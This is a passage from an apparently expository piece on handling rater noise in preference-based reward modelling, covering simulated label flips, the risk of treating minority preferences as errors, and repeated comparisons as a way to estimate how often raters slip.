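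This was one simulation with two features, and the first learner was given the type of heuristic the person used. A learner that wrongly assumed take-the-best might do no better than one that wrongly assumed weighing. Peltola and colleagues left tests with human decisions to future work.

### Artificial flips, minority views and repeated labels

Much of the evidence for explicit noise terms comes from labels that researchers reversed themselves. *CompassDPO*, Luo and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues all used such reversals in their tests, although Pan and colleagues argue that real noise varies between comparisons. Some benchmarks have used a wider range of errors. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021) could reverse their choices at a fixed rate, make more errors on close pairs, or give too much weight to the end of a clip.

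Random reversals favour methods that look for labels that contradict large score gaps. If the better answer is 3 points ahead, a Bradley–Terry rater picks the worse one 5 percent of the time. Reversing 20 percent of all labels raises this to 23 percent. Most of the contradictory labels on such pairs then come from the reversals, so a method that discounts them will do well. If real raters err mainly on close pairs, they would produce far fewer such labels. The theoretical guarantee of Luo and colleagues also covers reversed labels only on pairs whose score gap exceeds a threshold.

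Noise terms can also cause a minority preference to be treated as rater error. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer brief answers, 20 percent prefer detailed ones, and nobody makes mistakes. The standard model fits the 80 percent correctly. A developer who assumes an error rate of ε = 0.20 would correct that figure to (0.80 − 0.20)/0.60, or 100 percent, and conclude that nobody prefers detailed answers.

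Reliability estimates can spread this effect to other subjects. Suppose every rater mislabels 5 percent of comparisons by accident, and the minority disagrees with the majority on 30 percent of comparisons. If the model treats the majority's preferences as correct, it will estimate the minority's error rate at 32 percent. By the earlier formula, a majority rater's label then counts nearly four times as much as a minority rater's. This weighting applies to every comparison, including those about factual accuracy, where both groups are equally careful.

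The standard model also represents minority preferences poorly, since it reduces different rankings to one set of scores, but it weights everyone's labels equally. A developer who adds reliability parameters should therefore have evidence that raters with low reliability values actually make more errors.

It is hard to tell from ordinary training data how often raters slip, because a split between labels could come from slips, real differences in preference, or both. More labels from new raters would not show which. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that most datasets have too few raters per comparison to estimate even the split reliably. The paper used Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, to produce the labels it needed, but a model's labels cannot show how often human raters slip.

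Having the same raters repeat some comparisons would help much more. The repeated pairs should include some in which one answer is plainly better, since a changed answer there is unlikely to come from near-indifference. If raters slip on 5 percent of labels, they will change their answer on 9.5 percent of such pairs. With 500 repeats, fewer than 2 percent of the number of judgements in HelpSteer, a developer could estimate the slip rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. As in Birnbaum's true-and-error model, the developer could then treat raters who give the same minority answer twice as having a different preference rather than as unreliable.
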